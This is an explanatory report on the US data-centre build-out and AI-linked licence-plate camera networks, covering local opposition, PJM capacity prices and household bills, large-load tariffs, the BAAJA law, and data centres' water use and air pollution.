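# Data centres and AI-linked surveillance cameras: local consent, public oversight and the dispute over their social cost

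## What is being built, and why are data centres and police cameras opposed together?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Email, online shops, cloud storage and AI chatbots all depend on data centres. An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles, uses software to read their plates, and stores the time and place. Police forces use these cameras in networks that officers can search. The two technologies do different jobs, but in 2026 both met strong local opposition in the United States, often from the same people and with the same complaint that nobody had consulted them.

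### Inside a data centre

Servers do the computing, storage units hold the data, and networking equipment moves data between machines. All of this equipment gives off heat, so a data centre also needs cooling, which uses more power. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness, which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy the computers use. At a ratio of 1.3, a centre uses 30 units of energy on cooling and other services for every 100 the computers use.

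AI computing consists mainly of training, which feeds a model large amounts of data until it performs well, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer a user. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers run at about 80 per cent of their computing capacity. They assume about 20 per cent in 2030 for inference servers, whose load depends on when users make requests. Both kinds of work run mostly on specialised chips that use a lot of power in a small space. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

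The largest data centres are called "hyperscale". In the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher and critic of the industry, gives the standard definition as more than 10,000 square feet of floor space and more than 5,000 servers. An ordinary supermarket has more floor space than that, and Green thinks the definition is far behind what companies now build. Power use is a better measure. According to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, a traditional data centre uses 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a hyperscale AI centre can use more than 100 MW, as much electricity as 100,000 households. Green cites a project in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, with a planned load of 1.4 gigawatts (1,400 MW).

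Megawatt figures for data centres, such as those in planning notices, can mean two things. Nameplate capacity is the computing load that the building can serve. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power requested from the grid for the centre, including cooling and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that actual use is about half of interconnection capacity, though they warn that the evidence is thin. A centre with a 100 MW connection may therefore average 50 MW, or 438 gigawatt-hours a year, which matches the use of about 50,000 households. The comparison with 100,000 households holds only if the centre draws its full 100 MW around the clock.

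### The size and pace of the build-out

US spending on data-centre construction ran at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 93.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data reported by Peck (2026) in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. It overtook spending on traditional offices only in April 2025 and is now more than twice as high. Total US construction spending fell 2.7 per cent over the year to September 2026, to an annual rate of $2,186.1 billion, according to the US Census Bureau. The bureau counts the data-centre buildings but not the servers and racks inside them (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*), so total spending on data centres is a good deal larger.

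Data centre development is also spreading to new places. Virginia has long been the centre of the industry, and its data centres need 16.6 GW of grid power in 2026, up from 13 GW in 2025, according to 451 Research figures published by S&P Global. But more capacity is now proposed in Pennsylvania than in any other state. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, cites Berkeley Lab's October figures, which run to 16 September and put proposed capacity in Pennsylvania at 32.2 GW, more than 20 times the 1.5 GW in operation. Developers have also proposed several times the existing capacity in West Virginia, Kentucky, Wyoming, Louisiana and Indiana. Many of the councils now considering very large projects have probably never dealt with one.

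The table shows the three largest totals of proposed capacity alongside the February 2026 site counts from Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*.

| State | Sites operating | Sites planned | Proposed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 78 | 51 | 32.2 GW |
| Texas | 296 | 170 | 30.2 GW |
| Virginia | 398 | 287 | 24.9 GW |

Pennsylvania has few listed sites but many gigawatts, which suggests that the new projects are very large or that many of them arrived after February. The comparison is rough because Pew's "planned" column includes sites under construction and land that developers are only holding, and the two lists are seven months apart.

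Forecasters keep raising their estimates of data centre capacity. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of American capacity in 2030, 52 per cent more than the energy research firm expected seven months earlier. Smith and colleagues forecast 148 GW of interconnection capacity for the same year. They expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average draw of 74 GW, and assume that centres use half of the connection they request. 451 Research forecasts about 167 GW, including cryptocurrency mining. The forecasts differ partly because they count different things.

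All of these totals could prove too high. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data centre were behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects, totalling 87 GW. It also estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year. Smith and colleagues' central case would require 17.4 GW of new connections every year to 2030. Some developers hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by using their own gas plants.

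The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of all demand, and projects 950 TWh, or about 3 per cent, in 2030. Their share is much larger in the United States. Smith and colleagues estimate 4.7 per cent of national consumption in 2024 and 11.8 per cent in 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projects 9 to 17 per cent. EPRI worked from lists of construction projects and Smith's team from shipments of servers and chips, so the agreement between their projections makes both somewhat more credible.

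### How much of the growth is AI

Most of the data centre capacity being built is probably for AI, at least in the United States. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent worldwide in 2025, against 17 per cent for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030 while the total doubles. Smith and colleagues count 4.2 million servers with AI chips among the 30.9 million running in American data centres in 2024. Their central case for 2030 is nearly 19 million AI servers, almost 40 per cent of the total, so AI would account for most of the servers added in between. BloombergNEF expects AI training and inference to take more than half of American capacity.

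Better efficiency has not stopped the growth. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. Older kinds of demand are growing too. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, lists cryptocurrency and cloud storage alongside generative AI as causes of the boom.

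### The camera networks

Unlike ordinary CCTV, a plate-reader network doesn't need anyone to watch the pictures. Software turns each photograph into a database record, and officers can later search the records to see where a vehicle has been. Live facial recognition applies a similar idea to people, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list. In the American disputes, the buyers are mostly cities, counties and police departments that contract with a private vendor.

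The largest vendor is Flock Safety. Its network had 120,000 cameras in August 2026, according to *Flock cameras join data centers as a top AI boogeyman* (Solender, 2026). The cameras are in 49 states and scan 20 billion vehicles a month, by the company's count. Flock is so dominant that protesters and some legislators use its name for the whole technology.

### How the two fights met

Data centres became an election issue first, and Green traces their influence on voters to races in Virginia and Georgia in November 2025. Plate readers followed in the summer of 2026, after reports that police officers had misused them. In July, residents of Gwinnett County, Georgia, demanded that the county end its Flock contract (WSB-TV, *Gwinnett residents demand county cancel Flock cameras contract*, 2026). In August, residents of Plant City, Florida, challenged Flock's representative during a tense presentation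 to the city commission (Kveglis, *Plant City residents push back against Flock cameras during tense commission meeting*, 2026). In September, people in Springfield, Missouri, leapt from their seats in protest at a council vote on the cameras (Wilkins, *Crowd of Angry Citizens Loses It After City Council Fast-Tracks Resolution*, 2026). Opponents of data centres were filling council chambers in the same months, and in August the Memphis City Council approved a temporary moratorium on new ones.

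Some campaigners have come to treat opposition to data centres and to police cameras as one cause. DeFlock The USA's *120+ Flock Cameras Pulled* (2026), a post on an anti-camera campaign site, lists local votes on data centres alongside camera removals as signs that "surveillance fights are heating up nationwide".

Candidates quickly joined them. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, attacked data centres at a campaign event in July and in August released a video tying his Republican opponent to Flock. Chaz Molder, a Democratic candidate for the House in Tennessee, called the cameras "big government overreach", a phrase that usually comes from the right. Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop the federal government from buying such cameras. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an end to "AI mass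 surveillance". The governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both celebrated new data centre projects in 2025 but announced restrictions in the summer of 2026.

These are news reports of angry meetings and statements by people seeking votes. They are good evidence that politicians of both parties saw something to gain from the issue, but much weaker evidence of how many residents oppose both technologies. The two disputes plainly share a complaint about procedure. Green describes data-centre contracts released to the public with heavy redactions, and policymakers who sign non-disclosure agreements. El-Sayed objected that the cameras collect information "without you even noticing".

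### Do the cameras need the data centres?

Jake Johnson, a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota, told Solender that voters were angry partly because data centres and police cameras are "potentially linked together". They are linked in the sense that plate records have to be stored on servers. Showing that surveillance is a large part of what the new data centres are for would require a measurement that the main forecasts are not designed to provide. Smith and colleagues start from hardware shipments and divide AI work into training and inference. BloombergNEF also sorts capacity by type of computing. Neither method separates police work from other uses.

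Flock's cameras make 20 billion scans a month, or 240 billion a year. If each scan used one watt-hour in a data centre, which is probably far too much for reading a number plate, the total would be 0.24 TWh a year. That is about an eighth of 1 per cent of the 192 TWh that American data centres used in 2024. The watt-hour is a guess, and the total leaves out other vendors, video and facial recognition. But even at ten times the energy per scan, Flock's share would be only about 1.3 per cent. On this estimate, plate readers do not explain the building boom, and rejecting a data centre does nothing about a town's cameras.

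### Consent, oversight and social cost

Consent means that the people who will live with a project, or their elected officials, agree to it beforehand, knowing what it is and able to refuse. A hearing on a building that zoning rules already allow falls short of consent, because residents' objections could not stop it. So does a council vote on terms that voters could not find out.

Public oversight is the power of elected officials, regulators, courts and residents to see how a system works once it is in place, and to change it or end it. Consent matters most for data centres, because a town cannot easily undo one once it is built. A council can cancel a camera contract, but searches of the camera data take place out of public sight, so regular checks protect residents better than a single vote at the start.

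Economists define the social cost of an activity as its private cost, which falls on whoever carries it out, plus its external cost, which falls on people who neither chose it nor are compensated for it. A data-centre developer's private costs include the land, the building and the power. The external costs include a neighbour's lost sleep and any part of the cost of a new power line that other customers pay through their bills. For cameras, the private cost is what the city pays under its contract, and the external cost includes the fright of an innocent driver whom police stop at gunpoint because the software misread a plate. Benefits can also reach other people, as when a camera helps to find a missing person, so a high social cost does not by itself show that a project should be rejected. A town's consent is not enough to justify a project either, because some of the costs may fall on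 people in the next town, who had no vote.

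## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

Data centres have raised the cost of power in the mid-Atlantic states since the middle of 2025. Across the country, though, growing demand for electricity tended to go with lower average prices between 2019 and 2024. Both findings can be right, because a large new customer affects other people's bills in several ways, some of which lower them. The effects on bills also reach much further than noise or traffic, so a town that refuses a data centre can still pay more for power because another county in the same electricity market accepted one.

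### How one customer changes everyone's bill

Much of a utility's spending, such as on lines, substations and power plants, does not depend on how much electricity people use. The utility recovers these fixed costs by spreading them over the electricity it sells, so a new customer who buys a lot of power can lower the charge for everyone else. Data centres spread these costs especially well because they run day and night. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Headlines*, put data centres' load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) at 80 to 90 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for homes. Engineers size the grid for peak demand, so a customer with steady demand buys far more kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each megawatt of equipment.

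The cost of new equipment counts against this saving. If the grid lacks the capacity to supply a data centre, the utility has to build lines, substations or power plants, and it adds their cost to the total that customers pay.

A hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and annual sales of 10 TWh charges an average of 10 cents per kWh, excluding fuel. Data centres then add 5 TWh of annual sales. If serving them requires new equipment that costs $400 million a year, the average charge falls to 9.3 cents, which is $1,400 million divided by 15 TWh. If the equipment costs $700 million a year, the average rises to 11.3 cents. At $500 million, the average stays at 10 cents because the equipment costs 10 cents for each additional kWh sold.

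Customers do not all have to pay the average rate, because state regulators decide how to divide a utility's costs among households, businesses and large industrial users. In the $700 million case, charging the data centres 14 cents per kWh would leave everyone else paying 10 cents. Households can end up paying more even when the average falls. If the data centres in the $400 million case negotiated a rate of 7 cents, they would pay $350 million, and the other customers would pay the remaining $1,050 million, or 10.5 cents per kWh.

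Many utilities buy power in regional wholesale markets instead of generating it, and a new customer in these markets can also change the price. The effect is clearest in a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. The grid operator forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and tries to buy enough capacity to cover both. Plants in the same area generally receive the same price per megawatt. When a higher forecast pushes that price up, customers pay more for all of their capacity, including the part they needed anyway.

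Suppose existing customers need 100 GW of capacity, and new data centres raise its price by $50 per megawatt-day (one megawatt kept available for one day). Existing customers would then pay an extra 100,000 MW × $50 × 365 days, or about $1.8 billion a year, even if the data centres paid their own bills in full.

### Capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic

Something like this has happened in PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and power markets for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. The table takes its prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and its demand figures from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets for problems. Each delivery year starts in June, and a temporary price cap has applied since the auction for 2026/27.

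| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap | Data-centre demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 21.5 GW |

At auction prices, the capacity PJM bought was worth $2.2 billion for 2024/25 and $16.4 billion for 2028/29. PJM estimates that the 2028/29 total would have been $29.7 billion without the price cap.

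Monitoring Analytics compared the cost of each auction with an estimate of what it would have been if the forecast had contained no data centres. By that estimate, data centres account for $6.3 billion (38.2 per cent) of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, and $29.4 billion (46.2 per cent) of the cost of the last four auctions.

Not all of that money ends up on bills. PJM points out that some buyers own their plants or have long-term contracts, so the auction price does not affect them. Monitoring Analytics accepts that data centres did not cause the whole price increase. Coal plant closures also pushed prices up, as did PJM's new method for rating how far it can rely on each plant, which partly explains why the auctions now count less capacity.

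The total wholesale cost of power was $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The company also estimated that it would have been $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. The $11.10 difference is about 1.1 cents per kWh, or $10 a month for a household that uses 900 kWh, if its supplier passes on the full amount.

Most of the year's increase came from the price of energy itself, which rose by $23.47 per MWh while demand grew by only 2.5 per cent. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, noted that the monitor's estimate excludes any increase in energy or transmission prices caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told the publication that data centres had raised those prices too. If he is right, $10 a month is too low an estimate for a household whose supplier buys everything at market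 prices.

New Jersey's customers are among the most exposed, because the state's utilities buy their power through PJM's markets. Average electricity bills there rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by the state's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). The report attributes the increase partly to capacity prices and names data centres as the main cause of PJM's current risk of running short of power.

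High prices should attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW of the roughly 138,000 MW in the latest auction, so nearly all the money will go to capacity that already existed. PJM still fell 6.8 GW short of its target, which means thinner reserves and a greater risk of shortages. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about how many data centres will open. They also think that a price fixed for only one year is too weak an incentive to build a plant that must recover its cost over decades. The price cap protects customers now, but PJM warns that it can reduce investment.

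### Evidence that growth can lower rates

Bertolacini and colleagues cite a study of retail electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 by Ryan Wiser and others at Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory. It found that growth in a state's demand tended to reduce its average price, mainly by spreading fixed costs over more sales. An opinion article in Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, gives Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota as examples of states where demand grew and prices fell.

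The finding is good evidence against the idea that new demand always raises bills, but it is a poor guide to PJM today. The study period ended before June 2025, when PJM's capacity price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92, and none of the three states is in PJM, where capacity is now scarce. A grid with unused capacity can serve a new customer cheaply, while a grid that is already short must build or bid for more. Factories and electric heating, as well as data centres, add to a state's demand. An average can also fall while households pay more, as in the example with the 7-cent rate.

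Bertolacini and colleagues at E3, an energy consultancy, modelled one hypothetical 100 MW data centre in Virginia. CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The modelled centre buys power from Dominion, the state's main utility, under GS-5, Dominion's new rate for very large customers. The researchers assumed that the grid had no spare capacity, so Dominion would have to pay for new generation and transmission, which makes this a fairly strict test. Over the life of the equipment, the centre would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, in today's money, leaving other customers $37 million better off.

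The $37 million benefit grows to $166 million if the new power supply is cheap, and becomes a loss of $92 million if it is expensive. Either way, a single centre makes little difference to any one household. By E3's figures, the $37 million benefit is worth about 29 cents a year to a household that uses 900 kWh a month.

In E3's study, Bertolacini and colleagues compared what one data centre pays with what it costs to serve, leaving out recent movements in PJM's capacity price. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, estimated how much data centres as a group raise the price that everyone pays. A data centre can pass E3's test and still add to the bill of a household in another state. For customers in PJM, the monitor's estimate is more relevant, though E3's is useful for judging a utility's tariff.

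### Paying for demand that may never arrive

PJM buys capacity to meet the demand it expects. It forecasts that peak summer demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036, mainly because of data centres. Its forecast for 2028/29 includes 21.5 GW of data-centre demand, of which 16.4 GW is not already counted in existing demand.

Customers are paying for data centres that do not exist yet. Unbuilt centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, according to figures from PJM's market monitor published by Utility Dive. Over three auctions, forecast data centre demand above existing levels added $21.3 billion, or 45 per cent of the total cost. PJM later lowered its forecast for 2027/28, as the consultancy Charles River Associates notes in *Grid under pressure*, but the auction had already set the price.

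Local opposition adds to the uncertainty. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, warned in July 2026 that moratoriums, new taxes and cancelled projects were making it harder to predict how much capacity developers would build. If a town blocks a data centre after the auction for its opening year, customers across PJM may still pay a price based on the assumption that it would open. This is a good reason to leave doubtful projects out of the forecast, but not a reason for the town to accept the project. In October the US Energy Department asked for a system that tracks whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled, so that the cost of new generation falls on the customers responsible. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, called the filing a rare step.

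This risk is larger with power plants and power lines, which can take 30 to 50 years to pay off, while a capacity price lasts for one year. In much of the country, a regulated utility builds the plant and recovers the cost from its customers, whether or not the expected demand appears. Utilities overbuilt in the 1970s, when demand growth fell sharply, and customers paid for the surplus. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, which cost more than twice its original budget, regulators capped what Georgia Power could recover from customers at $7.5 billion and left shareholders to absorb $2.6 billion. Customers still paid the financing costs of the long delay.

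Private investors could carry the risk instead, but they charge for it. The Heatmap article, which argues for going back to regulated utilities, notes that the power producer NRG wants a yearly return of 12 to 15 per cent, while New York allows the utility Con Edison 8.6 per cent on its grid. On every $1 billion invested, the gap costs customers $30 million to $60 million a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of regulation, because a power plant is a riskier investment than a local grid. But it does explain why governments find it hard to protect customers from both high prices and the cost of unused plants. Customers can avoid much of the problem if data centres sign the long contracts.

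### Contracts for very large customers

States and utilities protect other customers from data centres' costs mainly through large-load tariffs, which are prices and terms that regulators approve for very large power users. Twenty-five utilities in 19 states have adopted one specifically for data centres, 18 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to a count that Bertolacini and colleagues cite. The stricter tariffs require the customer to pay a minimum charge even if it uses little power, sign a contract lasting many years, pay a fee if it leaves early, and put up collateral that the utility can keep if the bills go unpaid.

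Under GS-5, a centre that abandons its contract immediately owes the minimum charges for the whole 14-year term. A centre can give up to 20 per cent of its reserved capacity back without a fee, and up to 50 per cent if another customer takes its place, but only with three years' notice. Bertolacini and colleagues modelled the worst case, in which Dominion builds for a 100 MW centre that never opens and then finds no other use for the equipment. Other customers would lose $57 million under GS-5, compared with $415 million under the old tariff.

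That is a large improvement, but gaps remain. The $57 million assumes that Dominion collects the minimum charges, which may be hard if the developer is a new company with one failed project. Newcomers are behind about half of the largest projects, according to BloombergNEF. A 14-year contract is also much shorter than the life of the equipment, so other customers could have to pay the remaining cost if the centre closes in year 15. Most importantly, a utility's tariff does not affect the price set by a regional auction.

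On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their demand for energy and infrastructure. Bowring thinks they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because PJM buys capacity for them and everyone else in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation where they can, and PJM to buy capacity for the rest in a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

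A separate auction would address the capacity problem directly, because a higher price for data centres would no longer raise the price for households. It would also take uncertain forecasts out of the main auction. It would do less about energy prices, since data centres would still use the same fuel and plants as other customers. The benefit would shrink if data centres signed up existing plants, because that would leave less supply for the main auction.

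### Federal regulators and the new law

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can adopt only some of these remedies, because it regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission, while the states control retail rates and the siting of power plants. In June 2026 FERC told the major grid operators to fix their rules for connecting large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to Sorg and Paullin (2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

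The division of authority between FERC and the states soon caused trouble. PJM had proposed to cut off data centres during shortages unless they brought matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision blocked a rule that would have given data centres a strong reason to bring new supply.

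FERC was more receptive to the utility Duke Energy Carolinas, whose transmission rules for large loads it approved the same month. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" but said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*, 2026). In November the grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

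Congress then gave FERC a stronger mandate in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, with 15 Democrats in favour. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). President Trump signed it two days later (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

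Most of the law is about faster permits for energy projects, including changes to environmental review. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, written after the Senate vote. States can use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers. Utilities must also report their sales to data centres separately, which should make it easier to see who pays for what. Allie Rosenbluth of the campaign group Oil Change International called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry", partly because she expects it to bring more fossil fuel onto the grid.

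Two estimates of the savings date from before the Senate passed its amended version. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres would pay $55 billion towards transmission over about a decade, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Utilities would use the extra money to cut other customers' transmission charges. The consultancy Grid Strategies produced the paper with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

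*Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, uses a model of the whole energy system to project that household bills in 2040 would be $50 to $78 a year lower with the law than without it. This estimate combines the effects of the charging rules and easier permits, which would let cheaper power plants connect to the grid, so it does not show how much the charging rules alone would save.

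For customers in PJM, transmission is not where most of the recent increase came from. Transmission costs there rose by 5.6 per cent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while capacity costs rose by 207 per cent. The extra $35 billion averages $3.5 billion a year across the country, which is little more than half of what the monitor thinks data centres added to PJM's latest auction alone. King and colleagues note that the bill bans charging other customers for data-centre costs. A household that pays a higher auction price, however, is paying for its own capacity, and it is unclear whether the ban covers that. FERC may take some time to work out the details, since the law gives it so many new tasks that its main problem is deciding which to do first, according to McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*

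## What do data centres do to local water, air and quiet?

A data centre that pushes up capacity prices can raise electricity bills for households in a dozen states, but its noise affects only people nearby and its water usually comes from one local system. Nitrogen dioxide pollution is worst within a few kilometres of the source, while fine particles can harm people hundreds of kilometres downwind. How much a data centre affects a town's water, air and quiet depends mainly on how the operator cools the computers and where it gets the power.

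### Cooling with water or with electricity

Evaporative cooling carries the servers' heat away in water vapour, usually from a cooling tower. Air cooling, or dry cooling, blows outside air over radiators. It uses no water but needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid past the chips, so the loop itself needs little topping up. But if it releases its heat through a cooling tower, the centre still evaporates water. When a developer promises a "closed-loop" system, residents therefore can't judge how much water the centre will use without knowing how the system releases its heat.

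*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites new campuses in Louisiana where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand at summer peaks by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling. A town that insists on dry cooling protects its reservoir but increases demand on the grid on the hottest afternoons. It may also move some of the water use elsewhere, because most gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate water for cooling.

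Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the litres of water a data centre consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Computers drawing 100 MW use 2.4 million kWh a day. At 1.8 litres per kWh, the centre consumes about 4.3 million litres, or 1.1 million US gallons, a day. An American household uses roughly 300 gallons a day, so this equals the daily use of about 3,800 homes. WUE leaves out the water that power plants use to supply the centre's electricity.

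Withdrawal is all the water a data centre takes from the supply, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. Data centres consume about 75 per cent of what they withdraw, according to Han and colleagues. At that rate, the 100 MW centre would withdraw about 5.8 million litres a day. Other customers of public water systems consume about 12 per cent, because most of their water goes back through the sewers. Pipes and treatment works have to be sized for withdrawal, while consumption reduces the water left for people downstream.

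### The hottest days

Some centres evaporate water only in hot weather, so they can use a very large amount on a few days even if their annual total is modest. Water use on the busiest day is often six times the daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A centre that withdraws 73 million gallons a year averages 200,000 gallons a day, but at six times the average it needs 1.2 million on its busiest day. The utility has to build enough capacity for that day, which is usually also when residents use the most water.

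Operators rarely publish their peak water use. The best figures for single sites come from requests to water utilities and agreements with them, not from meter readings, so they show how much capacity a developer wants to reserve. Han and colleagues collected several of these figures from local records and news reports.

| Place | Data centre's request or allocation | Local supply |
|---|---|---|
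| Newton County, Georgia | 6 million gallons a day | The request could use up the county's spare supply |
| Wisconsin town | 1.2 million gallons a day | The town had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare |
| Indiana development district | 8 million gallons a day, available in 2031 | A six-year project will add 25 million gallons a day |
| Virginia county | 2 million gallons a day, rising to 8 million | The expansion would limit supply to nearby localities |

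The Georgia request equals the daily water use of about 20,000 homes. A representative of the county's water authority said "we just don't have the water". In Wisconsin, reports first described the request as water for cooling and later as water for fighting fires, so the centre may use far less than it has reserved. Its developer is paying more than $100 million for upgrades. One technology company has committed up to $400 million to public water infrastructure around its Louisiana campuses. Such spending can give residents better pipes, but without it they can face higher water rates or have less water to spare in a drought.

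### Are the popular figures exaggerated?

*The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for opponents of new projects from the research group AI Now Institute, compares the water consumption of a single data centre with that of a city of 50,000 people, which is badly misleading for an ordinary data centre. The comparison comes from a 2022 article on the website of Sensorex, a company that makes water sensors. Americans each use about 80 gallons a day at home, so 50,000 people use about 4 million gallons, nearly four times what the 100 MW example consumes. The comparison is possible for the very largest sites, since a few planned campuses could reach 8 million gallons on a peak day.

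National totals also support the view that concern about water use is overstated. Han and colleagues project that American data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they use it as intensively as they did in 2024. That would be 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of withdrawals from public systems, and large gains in efficiency could halve the amount.

Data centres draw water from local systems, not a national supply. A utility can't easily bring in water from far away, and developing a new source can take 20 years or more. Between 2024 and 2030, American data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new peak capacity. For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. Most of the new demand would fall on a few communities. Even Loudoun Water, which serves more than 300,000 people in Northern Virginia, might not cope if every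 data centre in its area used evaporative cooling in summer.

For a council considering a project, the effect on local water matters more than data centres' share of national water use. The national figure doesn't show how much strain a centre would put on one reservoir in August. Its small size is still a good reason not to treat every data centre as a threat to the water supply, and centres with dry cooling hardly affect it. The people at risk are the other customers of the same water system and the users downstream, however far they live from the building.

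### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Data centres pollute the air through the power plants that supply them and sometimes through on-site generators. Burning fuel releases nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which irritates the lungs. It also releases fine particles (PM2.5), which travel deep into the lungs and raise the risk of early death. NOx can also turn into fine particles over several hours, by which time the wind may have carried it into another state.

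Most centres keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them mainly for testing, often for 10 to 20 hours a year. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, report that Virginia's data centres are permitted to emit about 13,000 short tons of NOx a year from these generators and emitted about 7 per cent of that amount in 2023. During a long regional blackout, generators in Northern Virginia could, in the worst case, emit more than half as much NOx as all the region's sources normally do in a year.

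Gas turbines, which some developers use to avoid the wait for a grid connection, are a bigger change because they can run all day for months. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that by mid-2026 developers had plans for 189 GW of gas-fired capacity to supply American data centres directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. Whether turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR) mattered a great deal in Memphis, because SCR can remove about 90 per cent of a turbine's NOx, using ammonia to turn it into nitrogen and water.

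### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024. The data centre is next to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. Within a few months, members of the public found 35 gas turbines running at the site without permits, according to a legal notice from the environmental law group Earthjustice.

Early measurements did not show a sharp rise in air pollution around xAI's data centre in Memphis. University of Memphis researchers entered the company's reported emissions into a model recommended by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They estimated that fine particles (PM2.5) would rise by about 1 per cent in the neighbourhoods they studied, 4 and 11 kilometres away, where levels were already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and two days of measurements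 in June 2025 agreed with the model for the pollutants that the laboratory could detect (The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*). The city also reported "no dangerous levels" after tests that month, but described the tests as a snapshot. Environmental groups criticised the city's testing and set up their own (MLK50, 2025).

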